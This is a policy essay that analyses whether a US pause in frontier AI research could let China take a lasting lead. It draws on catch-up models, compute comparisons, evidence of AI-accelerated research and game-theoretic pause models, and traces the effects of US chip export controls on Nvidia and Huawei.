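A separate dispute is how much time a pause needs to provide. Amodei thinks the extra year or two he hopes to gain could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help.

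Amodei and Lifland are partly judging by different standards, since a delay could greatly reduce a risk without making it very small. But in his second essay Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and Lifland objects that Amodei seems to expect this from a mainly domestic slowdown.

Gan's numbers support Amodei's view that a year or two is available, and Lifland's that many years are not. A one-year halt would use up the whole 12-month catch-up time. With the constant speeds of the simple model, a leader that instead worked at half speed for two years would also delay its progress by one year, but would keep 40 per cent of its original gap. In the full model, a leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The slowest constant effort that keeps it from falling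 behind stretches this to about 47 months, a delay of nearly two and a half years, with the follower drawing level just as the leader finishes. In the model, one country cannot delay for many years and stay in front unless its lead is much longer than any recent estimate.

Anthropic has suggested that the United States might gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and the evasion of chip controls. That would roughly match the extra time Amodei wants, but the United States does not have that lead today.

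The speed limit Amodei has proposed would use up much less of the lead. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland projects that such a rule, if it started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment, which Lifland expects would delay those milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the proposed rule would fit within the usual American lead and provide much less than a year of extra time.

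Unlike Amodei, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

Beijing's response to the September calls gives little reason to expect a quick agreement. But those calls were essays by company executives, and Beijing might take an actual pause more seriously. The United States could find out without risking its whole lead. In Gan's main case, 59 per cent of the gap would remain after a three-month halt, and China would need another nine months to draw level.

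## Whether a lost AI lead could be regained

If the United States paused for longer than its lead allows, a Chinese model could become the best in the world. The loss would be permanent only if American laboratories could not retake the lead at a bearable cost after resuming work. The Chinese developer would have the better model, but the American laboratories might still have several times as many chips. Their recovery would depend largely on which advantage matters more.

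### The chips that a pause leaves in place

Parrack, of the research group Forethought, argued in October 2026 that America's real advantage is its compute. Its capability lead over China is only a few months, but he puts its compute at about nine times China's and thinks the compute lead is worth years. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 per cent of total capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of a little over six to one. A pause in research uses up the capability lead but leaves the chips in place. Parrack also assumes that companies would keep selling AI services during a slowdown, so their data centres would stay busy.

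With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments at once and put more AI researchers to work, but its research speeds up less than proportionally because some of the work has to happen in sequence. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speedup is roughly the square root of the compute advantage, the same diminishing return that Gan assumes.

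Suppose a pause has left the American laboratory behind by six months of work at the Chinese laboratory's pace. If it resumes at 1.9 times that pace, it gains 0.9 months on its rival every month and catches up in under seven months. Alternatively, it could follow Parrack's suggestion to set research compute at, say, twice China's and use the rest for safety and security. By the square-root rule, American research would then be about 1.4 times as fast as China's, and catching up would take a little over 14 months.

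These calculations assume that the Chinese laboratory's better model does not speed up the laboratory's research. People who expect a permanent loss reject that assumption.

### Three objections to relying on compute

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not, if export controls failed during the slowdown, and if the United States lost its lead by accident.

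Pooling China's chips would weaken his argument more than the nine-to-one ratio suggests. If five American companies shared their country's compute equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used every chip in China. By the square-root rule, each would do research about 1.3 times as fast and would need about 18 months to make up a six-month deficit. A company that kept half its chips for customers would have no advantage. A joint American project would restore the full ratio, though rival companies would probably need government help to form one. But pooling would also take chips from the factories and hospitals where, according to Chan, Beijing most wants to use AI.

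If export controls failed, the compute advantage would shrink and the case for recovery would weaken. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 also differ on whether the controls hold. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* forecasts that Chinese chipmakers will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has built the machines that print the most advanced chips. A short pause could fit within that period, but a pause of many years would need the controls to hold for much longer.

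An accidental loss of the lead would test whether such a loss is permanent. Parrack thinks that if American and Chinese models were roughly equal, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China, and several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. This is a reasonable answer to a small Chinese lead, but a much weaker answer to a large one, since nine weaker systems may not be able to do what one stronger system can.

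### Overtaken, but first to finish

In a much worse accident in Gan's model, the leader from his main case stays paused for 36 months instead of the 12 that its lead allows. The follower is ahead for about two years, but in month 39.6 the leader is still first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The result has two causes. Once the follower overtakes the leader, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. The leader's compute also doubles every six months, even while it does no capability research. After 36 months it has 64 times as much compute as at the start and can do research eight times as fast, so work that would have taken 18 months takes 3.6.

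Extending Gan's equations shows that the follower moves slowly once it is alone. When the leader resumes, the follower is about a fifth of the way to the final milestone, and the leader overtakes it within two months.

The recovery depends heavily on the 13 per cent. Gan also considers followers that copy less and do more of their own research. His equations give these results for a leader that pauses at the start of the period:

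| Follower's research speed, relative to the leader's | Follower draws level | Follower finishes if the leader stays paused | Longest pause after which the leader still finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main case) | Month 12 | Month 48 | 46 months |
| 0.27 | Month 9 | Month 37 | 33 months |
| 0.42 | Month 8 | Month 31 | 24 months |
| 0.71 | Month 6 | Month 24 | 13 months |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | Month 4 | Month 20 | 4 months |

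In every row except the last, the leader can lose its lead and still finish first. But it can recover from a three-year pause only in the main case. Parrack estimates that American research would be 1.9 times as fast as the follower's. This gives the follower a relative speed of about 0.53, which puts the longest recoverable pause between 13 and 24 months.

Even the main case requires the leader to keep adding chips while it pauses. If American companies bought no chips for 36 months, they would resume at their original speed and need the full 18 months, finishing in month 54, six months after the follower. Investors might well stop paying for new data centres if the laboratories could not use them.

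A slowdown could avoid this by moving chips to other work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose shifting compute from capability research to serving customers and safety research. In their example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, while the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast self-reinforcing progress, by about a year. The companies would still earn money from their chips and have a reason to buy more.

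### Why a lost lead might never come back

Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, holds the opposite view. In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) quotes him warning of "losing a lead that is never recoverable". During the Cold War, the United States could close a gap in missiles by building them faster. But Brose thinks AI could improve so quickly that a country that fell behind could never catch up, because each generation of AI helps build the next.

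For this to happen, better AI has to speed up research by enough to outweigh whatever extra compute the other side has. In Gan's model, research becomes ten times as fast between the milestone when AI automates machine learning engineering and the final milestone. At that rate, a Chinese lead of 28 per cent of the distance between the two milestones would cancel a 1.9-fold American speed advantage. Cancelling the much larger advantage in Gan's main case would take a lead of 88 per cent.

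The time this takes depends on when the lead changes hands. At full American speed, the first 28 per cent of the distance takes almost a year, while the last 28 per cent takes about five weeks. A country that fell behind early would have months to use its extra chips to catch up, but one that fell behind near the end could lose its advantage in research speed within weeks. If research does speed up tenfold, Brose's claim is therefore much more plausible for the final stage of recursive self-improvement than for the present one.

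The claim also assumes that a country that has fallen behind cannot catch up by copying the leader. Diffusion could help the United States as it has helped China. Gan does not account for this, since the leader in his analysis learns nothing from a follower that has overtaken it. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so American laboratories could study them in detail. But Beijing might stop its companies from releasing models once they were clearly the best in the world.

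### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the data include models from other laboratories.

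METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

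Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but laboratories also need compute to test ideas. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has good reason to give them more chips for testing. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

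(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone raises progress by about 46 per cent, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. This matters for recovery because a rival with a better model but few chips would get only part of the benefit. Under the same formula, a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute and the same labour would progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to Parrack's figure.

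AI progress can speed up even without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that capability began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That speedup probably came from a new method, which other laboratories could adopt.

If self-improvement doubled one laboratory's pace while its rival continued at the pace both had before, a six-month lead would grow to 18 months within a year, counted in months of progress at the old pace. Public comparisons between American and Chinese models, such as Kimi K3's scores, do not show the gap widening in anything like this way.

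But public comparisons could miss the change. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on newly released Anthropic data, describes three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

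METR's evidence therefore supports the first part of Brose's argument, that AI speeds up the work of building AI. It does not show that a party with a better model increases its lead over one with more compute. Nobody has yet seen a clear test of that, because the United States has led in both models and compute.

### Algorithms or chips?

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in December that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in AI capability (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to 机器之心, his colleague Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

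At first sight this weakens Parrack's case. If a laboratory can train a leading model with a modest amount of compute, China has enough chips to do it too. RAND noted in 2025 that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models.

Kaplan's two statements are consistent if laboratories need a lot of compute to discover the better algorithms. A training run uses the method that worked, but finding that method also involved experiments that failed. In that case, a country with few chips can train a good model once it knows the method, but has more trouble discovering it.

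Some algorithms also work much better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Such methods are worth most to whoever has the most chips. They also make it harder for AI to improve itself without more hardware, although Davidson thinks this effect is probably small.

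If American laboratories paused for a year, they would lose a year of algorithmic progress, which Kaplan credits with most of the recent improvement in models. But they could learn an algorithm from a paper, a released model or a new employee, whereas China would have to build or buy the chips it lacks. Because algorithms matter so much, a lead is easier both to lose and to regain. Recovery would be much harder if the leading Chinese laboratories kept their best methods secret and improved them faster than anyone could copy them.

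### What a short lead could be used for

A rival could also make a short lead permanent by using it to stop everyone else from catching up. Writers on AI call the power to do this a decisive strategic advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first reaches roughly human-level general AI will win by using it for strategic gain.

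This argument depends on the leader turning a better model into military or economic power before others can respond. The leader would have to design weapons or cyberattacks, build or deploy them, and defeat a nuclear-armed state that could anticipate the attack. Bauschard asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and logistics. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, there would be little reason to assume that the country that built it would still control it. Either country might lose control, so this is an objection to racing as much as to the fear of losing.

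Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, thinks being first matters only in some areas. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette, *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he compares AI models to cars that keep getting faster. A racing driver cares whether a car can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but most people would be happy with 100. Furman expects a shrinking group of users to need the very best model, and he sees no point at which the race would be over.

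Furman points out that ordinary customers can switch chatbots fairly easily and, unlike with Facebook, don't need to use the same one as their friends. On his account, an American company that fell behind for a year could win back many customers by releasing a better model, much as satellite manufacturers won back orders once they could compete.

He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where he thinks the second-best model "just may not work". This directly challenges Parrack's idea of outnumbering Chinese attackers with AI defenders. Running nine times as many weaker models may not help if a superior model can find flaws they miss, though numbers could make up for quality if the weaker models can find most of the same flaws given more time. Knowing which is true would help more than any estimate of market share in determining whether a short loss of the lead could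 cause lasting harm.

### How beliefs about permanence affect a pause

The more a government expects the winner to gain, the less willing it will be to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this with two countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing if *W* is 1, and does almost as well as the winner if *W* is small.

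A country that races increases its chance of winning but accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The catastrophe costs both countries *C*, measured against the value of a safe win. A mutual pause is stable if neither country would do better by breaking it. The country behind has more to gain by racing, and it keeps to the pause if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *P* − 1,

where *P* is the other country's chance of winning if both pause and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. With σ at 0.1, as in the paper's main example, the formula gives the following minimum costs of catastrophe:

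| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Winner takes everything (*W* = 1) | *W* = 0.7 | *W* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

If the winner takes everything and the leader is a strong favourite, the country behind will keep to the pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. If the winner's advantage, *W*, is only 0.3, that threshold drops to 0.4 times. Politicians who describe any loss of the lead as permanent are in effect claiming that *W* is high. If Beijing believes them, it has more reason to race, and a mutual pause becomes harder to reach.

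The result also fits *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), which predicts that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Terms that let the weaker side share the benefits would lower *W* for both countries.

The model cannot show whether a country could regain a lost lead, because it ends when one country builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing country might in reality keep trying to build its own. This would matter most if the first superintelligence did not give its owner the power to prevent a second.

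### What carries over from spinning mills and enrichment plants

Learning is the mechanism of lasting displacement that applies most clearly to AI. French spinners became more productive while British yarn was scarce, and Chinese researchers would likewise gain experience during an American pause. Sunk costs matter less, because laboratories replace their chips every few years and many customers can switch models easily.

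Outdated plants explain the final loss of the American lead in uranium enrichment better than the 1974 freeze on orders does. An AI pause could lead to a similar loss in compute if American companies stopped building data centres. Lifting the pause would then be easier than making up the missing investment.

AI can help build its own successor, and a rival that took the lead might use it to stop the United States from regaining that lead. The earlier cases, such as yarn and Brazilian soybeans, are no guide here because those products could do neither. Both possibilities become more serious as AI takes over more of the research, so a pause now would probably be easier to recover from than an equally long pause near the end of that process. The later pause would give a rival less time to overtake the United States, but could leave the United States too little time to respond.

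## Chip export controls: lost sales and slower rivals

Unlike a pause, chip export controls let the leader continue its own research and are meant to slow its rivals. When the US government stops Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling to China, Nvidia loses market share so that American labs can keep a wider lead in compute.

Chip export controls are meant to work by reducing sales to China, so a fall in Nvidia's sales there is not evidence that they have failed. The controls backfire if they lead Chinese chipmakers to replace the missing chips, in both number and quality, much sooner than they otherwise would have.

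### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed two slower chips, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits. A year later Washington tightened the limits to cover those too, and Nvidia designed another compliant chip, the H20.

Nvidia's H20 chip was legal to export to China until April 2025, when the Commerce Department restricted it, partly because a DeepSeek model had shown that China was further ahead than many people thought. The department told Nvidia that the restriction would last "for the indefinite future", and Nvidia took a charge of about $5 billion. By July the government had promised to license the chip, as Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recounts.

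Few Chinese customers came back, and Nvidia never got the large orders it had hoped for. Chinese regulators summoned the company at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the H20. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call, out of total revenue of $57 billion.

President Trump next agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip. From January 2026 the Commerce Department reviewed applications case by case, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The chips had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff on them. In July a senior official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deliveries picked up in the autumn,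 and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-family chips under licence in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 Washington restricted another source of compute for Chinese companies, the American chips they rent in data centres abroad. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies these companies with a significant amount of computing power, defined as the equivalent of roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to customers with American headquarters. The rule formally scraps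 most of a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

### What Nvidia lost in China

Estimates of market share agree that Nvidia has lost a great deal of ground in China but not on how much:

| Period | Nvidia's share of AI chips in China | Chinese suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 90% or more | Small |
| 2025, according to Bernstein | About 40% | Huawei alone about 40% |
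| 2025, according to IDC | Not given here | 41%, about half of it Huawei's |
| First half of 2026, according to IDC | 34% | At least 47%, including Huawei's 28% |

The first row and the 2025 figures from IDC, a research firm, come from Chan's testimony to Congress. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) gives the estimates by Bernstein, a brokerage, which also forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to 8 per cent in 2026. That forecast is hard to reconcile with IDC's figure of 34 per cent for the first half of the year. Even if Nvidia sold nothing in the second half, the market would have to more than triple between the two halves for Nvidia's annual share to be 8 per cent. Bernstein may be measuring something other than units, or its forecast may be wrong.

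Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 per cent from a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Huawei's increase was about half the size of Nvidia's decline of about 530,000.

It is unclear which models made up Nvidia's 678,000 chips. In June its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the H200 had yet to earn any revenue in China, so most of the chips must have been weaker products or have arrived through intermediaries. IDC did not say whether its count included Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). American rules ban the sale of these chips to China, but smugglers bring some in.

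Nvidia's revenue from China grew in the first years of the controls. According to its annual reports, revenue from all products in China and Hong Kong rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. Demand for AI chips grew so fast that revenue rose even though Nvidia could not sell its best chips there. Its AI chip sales in China collapsed in 2025, after the US restricted the H20 chip and Beijing responded coolly to the reversal of that restriction.

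Nvidia can easily bear the loss for now. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales was about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for that quarter, which was up 110 per cent from a year earlier. Huang has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, but Nvidia could not have earned all of that on top of its existing sales. In late 2025 it was short of memory and manufacturing capacity, and its cloud customers had sold all their computing power. While chips are scarce, those that Nvidia does not sell in China can go to American data centres. The 1980 grain embargo redirected trade in a similar way, but redirected chips also add to the American lead in compute.

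### Why Chinese chipmakers cannot make enough

Huawei nearly doubled its shipments in a year, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers tracked by IDC shipped more than before. Chinese companies still want more chips than they can get.

China's main obstacle is chipmaking equipment. Lithography machines print circuits on silicon with light, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to draw finer lines. China cannot buy EUV machines, so its factories print each fine layer in several passes on older equipment. Each extra pass can introduce defects, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work) and raises the cost of each working chip. Chan expects fabrication to remain China's main bottleneck in the near term, although its factories aim to raise advanced chip production fivefold within one to two years.

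AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that send data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. Two South Korean companies and one American company made nearly all of it when the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. A Chinese company that can make more processors may therefore still lack the memory to turn them into finished AI chips.

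Software is a smaller obstacle to switching from Nvidia's chips than it used to be. Most AI developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have to rework them to use other chips. Huawei has made its latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, more compatible with CUDA, and DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips. An analyst at Morningstar still does not expect an abrupt switch.

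Some production targets look optimistic. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, planned to deliver 500,000 chips. IDC put Cambricon's share at 5 per cent of a market of about 2 million chips in the first half of the year, or about 100,000 chips. Cambricon would have to ship four times as many in the second half to meet its target.

### Did the controls give the market to Huawei?

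A Brookings article argues that export controls strengthened Huawei, or soon would. If Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, Huawei has more customers and more reason to invest. It earns money from each generation of chips and learns how to improve the next. The article recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, so that Huawei has less to gain.

The article offers little data, but Nvidia's record before the controls supports its argument. In 2014 China set out to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030, yet in 2022 Nvidia still had at least 90 per cent of the country's AI chip market. Government money was evidently not enough to make Chinese companies buy Chinese AI chips. Developers who could get Nvidia's chips and software had little reason to help Huawei fix the faults in its own. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers the demanding customers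 they had lacked, much as Japan's 2019 licensing rules led Korean chipmakers to test acid from local suppliers.

Chan thinks two sets of American measures sharply accelerated China's chip programme. The first cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its chips, and prevented the sale of EUV machines to China. The second was the controls of 2022 and 2023. This complicates any comparison with Chinese policy before 2022, because China was already reacting to American restrictions by then. Even without the October 2022 rules, Huawei would have been unable to use TSMC and would have badly wanted another supplier.

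Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to replace foreign chips anyway. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, doubts that letting Nvidia sell to China would change Beijing's pursuit of self-sufficiency. Beijing's behaviour since 2025 supports his view. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, Beijing held most of them back. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted companies to prioritise Chinese chips for running models.

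But Beijing made these choices after years of American controls. By 2025 it had a domestic supplier good enough to protect and had seen Washington change the rules repeatedly. If China had never lost access to Nvidia's chips, its government might have been less eager to give them up. The refusals show that China now wants to do without Nvidia, but not that it would have wanted this just as much in 2022.

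The refusals also weaken the case for reopening sales. Brookings hoped that American chips would draw customers away from Huawei, but Beijing can keep those chips out. If the controls helped to create Beijing's resistance to American chips, Brookings was right about the damage, but reopening sales has come too late to repair it.

### How much compute do the controls keep from China?

Anthropic and others who favour the controls care more about the compute gap than about Nvidia's sales. Their argument depends on a different counterfactual, in which Chinese companies without the controls would have bought many more American chips and used them to close the gap in AI capability.

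Chinese buyers clearly want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules. At list price, the order is worth more than $35 billion, twice what Nvidia earned in China in the year to January 2025.

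Chinese companies' budgets would limit how many chips they buy even without controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Part of the difference may come from the controls, because a company does not budget for chips it cannot buy. But Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, would have to spend more than four times as much each year to match Microsoft. The controls can therefore explain only part of the gap in compute, which some estimates put at nine to one.

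Beijing is responsible for another part of the shortage. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. That is almost as many chips as Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of the year. The figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would pay for fewer than 100,000 H200s at close to last year's price. But if even half of the reported number is waiting, China's import policy is depriving it of a large amount of compute, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole shortage to Washington.

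### Slower now, faster later

Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends on how much they speed up Chinese production.

Suppose China could import 100 units of computing power a year without controls and 30 with them. Its own factories make 20 units in the first year, and under the controls their output grows by 60 per cent a year. Chinese companies buy everything they can get.

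| Year | Supply with controls | Supply without controls, if Chinese output would have grown 25% a year | Supply without controls, if it would have grown 60% a year anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 62 | 125 | 132 |
| 3 | 81 | 131 | 151 |
| 4 | 112 | 139 | 182 |
| 5 | 161 | 149 | 231 |
| 6 | 240 | 161 | 310 |

If the controls raised growth in Chinese output from 25 to 60 per cent, they reduce China's supply of compute for four years and increase it from the fifth. China's cumulative supply stays lower than it would have been without the controls until the seventh year. If Chinese output would have grown at 60 per cent anyway, the controls reduce China's supply by 70 units every year.

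The real controls are now four years old, and Chinese companies are still short of chips. So any crossover has probably not arrived, although Beijing's import policy is also contributing to the shortage. Someone who expects AI to reach its most dangerous stage within a few years might accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2032 in exchange for less Chinese compute now. That stronger industry is more of a worry for someone who expects the competition to last decades.

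Controls on chipmaking equipment matter more to this trade-off than controls on chips. Banning chip sales gives Huawei customers, while banning equipment sales limits how many of them it can supply. If Washington allowed chip sales but kept the equipment controls, Nvidia would probably sell more and Huawei would learn less, but Chinese laboratories would have more compute for as long as Beijing let the chips in. Lifting only the equipment controls would be the worst combination for the United States, because Huawei would keep its protected market and gain the means to supply it.

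### Will Nvidia's Chinese customers return?

The controls have never had a believable end date. The US government restricted the H20 indefinitely, then reversed the decision about three months later. It later approved a better chip, but Nvidia stopped shipping it within a year. Chinese customers therefore have good reason to keep a second supplier.

The Chinese substitutes are good enough for some work. Industry analysts consider Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, but the H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips lack, and its software makes it especially useful for training. Consistent with this difference, Beijing reportedly prefers Chinese chips for running models but allows H200s for training. Nvidia's losses are therefore likely to last longest in chips for running models.

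Chinese chipmakers have invested in factories, and their customers have spent time adapting software. Neither group will abandon that investment if the US government issues more export licences. The Chinese government also supports the makers of chipmaking equipment, so Chinese producers could survive even if customers went back to Nvidia for a few years.

Nvidia still has an underlying cost advantage because TSMC can make its chips on EUV machines, with better yields than a Chinese factory can get from older equipment. If Chinese companies could choose freely, many would probably buy from Nvidia again, as British mills went back to American cotton. But they need Beijing's permission to import even the chips that Washington allows, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026).

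Nobody seems to believe that Nvidia has returned for good. Beijing does not want to rely on it, and Nvidia left licensed H200-class chips out of its forecast in November.

Nvidia is therefore very unlikely to regain 90 per cent of the Chinese market, and part of the loss will probably outlast the controls. The controls seem to have brought the loss forward by several years, since Beijing's own policies had made little difference by 2022. It is much less certain that Nvidia would have kept most of the market into the 2030s without them. The best test would be a year in which both governments let Chinese companies buy whatever they liked. If Nvidia's share stayed low, that would show that customers had moved to Chinese suppliers, while a sharp rise would show that the two governments' restrictions explain most of today's loss. The order for 3 million weaker cards could provide a partial test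 if Beijing lets them in.

### Sales in other countries

Brookings also fears that Huawei will use its strength at home to win customers abroad. Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its AI chips became nearly as good as American ones, customers there might prefer a data centre that worked well with the Huawei equipment they already owned.

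So far Huawei has few chips to export because China does not make enough advanced chips to meet demand at home. Wang expects Chinese chips to gain market share in places like Southeast Asia only as production grows and prices become more competitive. A lasting loss of sales in third countries is therefore a risk for later in the decade.

The November rule could increase that risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop Chinese companies from evading the controls through data centres in third countries. But a Malaysian or Brazilian company with no connection to China now needs a licence too, while an American company building in the same country may not. American satellite makers lost orders after 1999 when their customers in friendly countries faced similar paperwork.

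Those customers could order from Europe at once, but a Malaysian company today would struggle to find enough good chips anywhere else. Washington therefore has some time to make its licensing fast and predictable before Nvidia loses many customers to slow approvals. The rule will also end some sales directly, because data centres that mainly serve Chinese companies may not get licences. It even affects chips that Washington has already approved for Chinese buyers, because each company has to keep most of its H200 allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

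The clearest sign of lasting damage would be large foreign orders for Huawei's chips, especially from customers who had applied for Nvidia's and given up waiting. A few small orders would be weaker evidence, because Beijing might subsidise them for diplomatic reasons even while Chinese companies were still short of chips. The damage would be slight if the licences came through within weeks and Nvidia kept nearly all the large orders in the five countries.

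### Has the capability gap narrowed?

The controls could narrow the gap they are meant to preserve, either in chips or in AI models, but there is little sign of this in chips so far. On a generous reading, Huawei's best chips are roughly comparable to an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2024, and Nvidia has released two newer generations since. Huawei compensates by linking hundreds or thousands of chips into one system, which uses more electricity than American equivalents. Its shipments grew by at most 91 per cent in the year to mid-2026, while Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October. Units and revenue are different measures, but these figures are not evidence that China is catching up in total compute.

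The controls have had less effect on AI models than their supporters might have hoped. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the best American models. They would probably be closer with several times as much compute, but no one can say how much closer.

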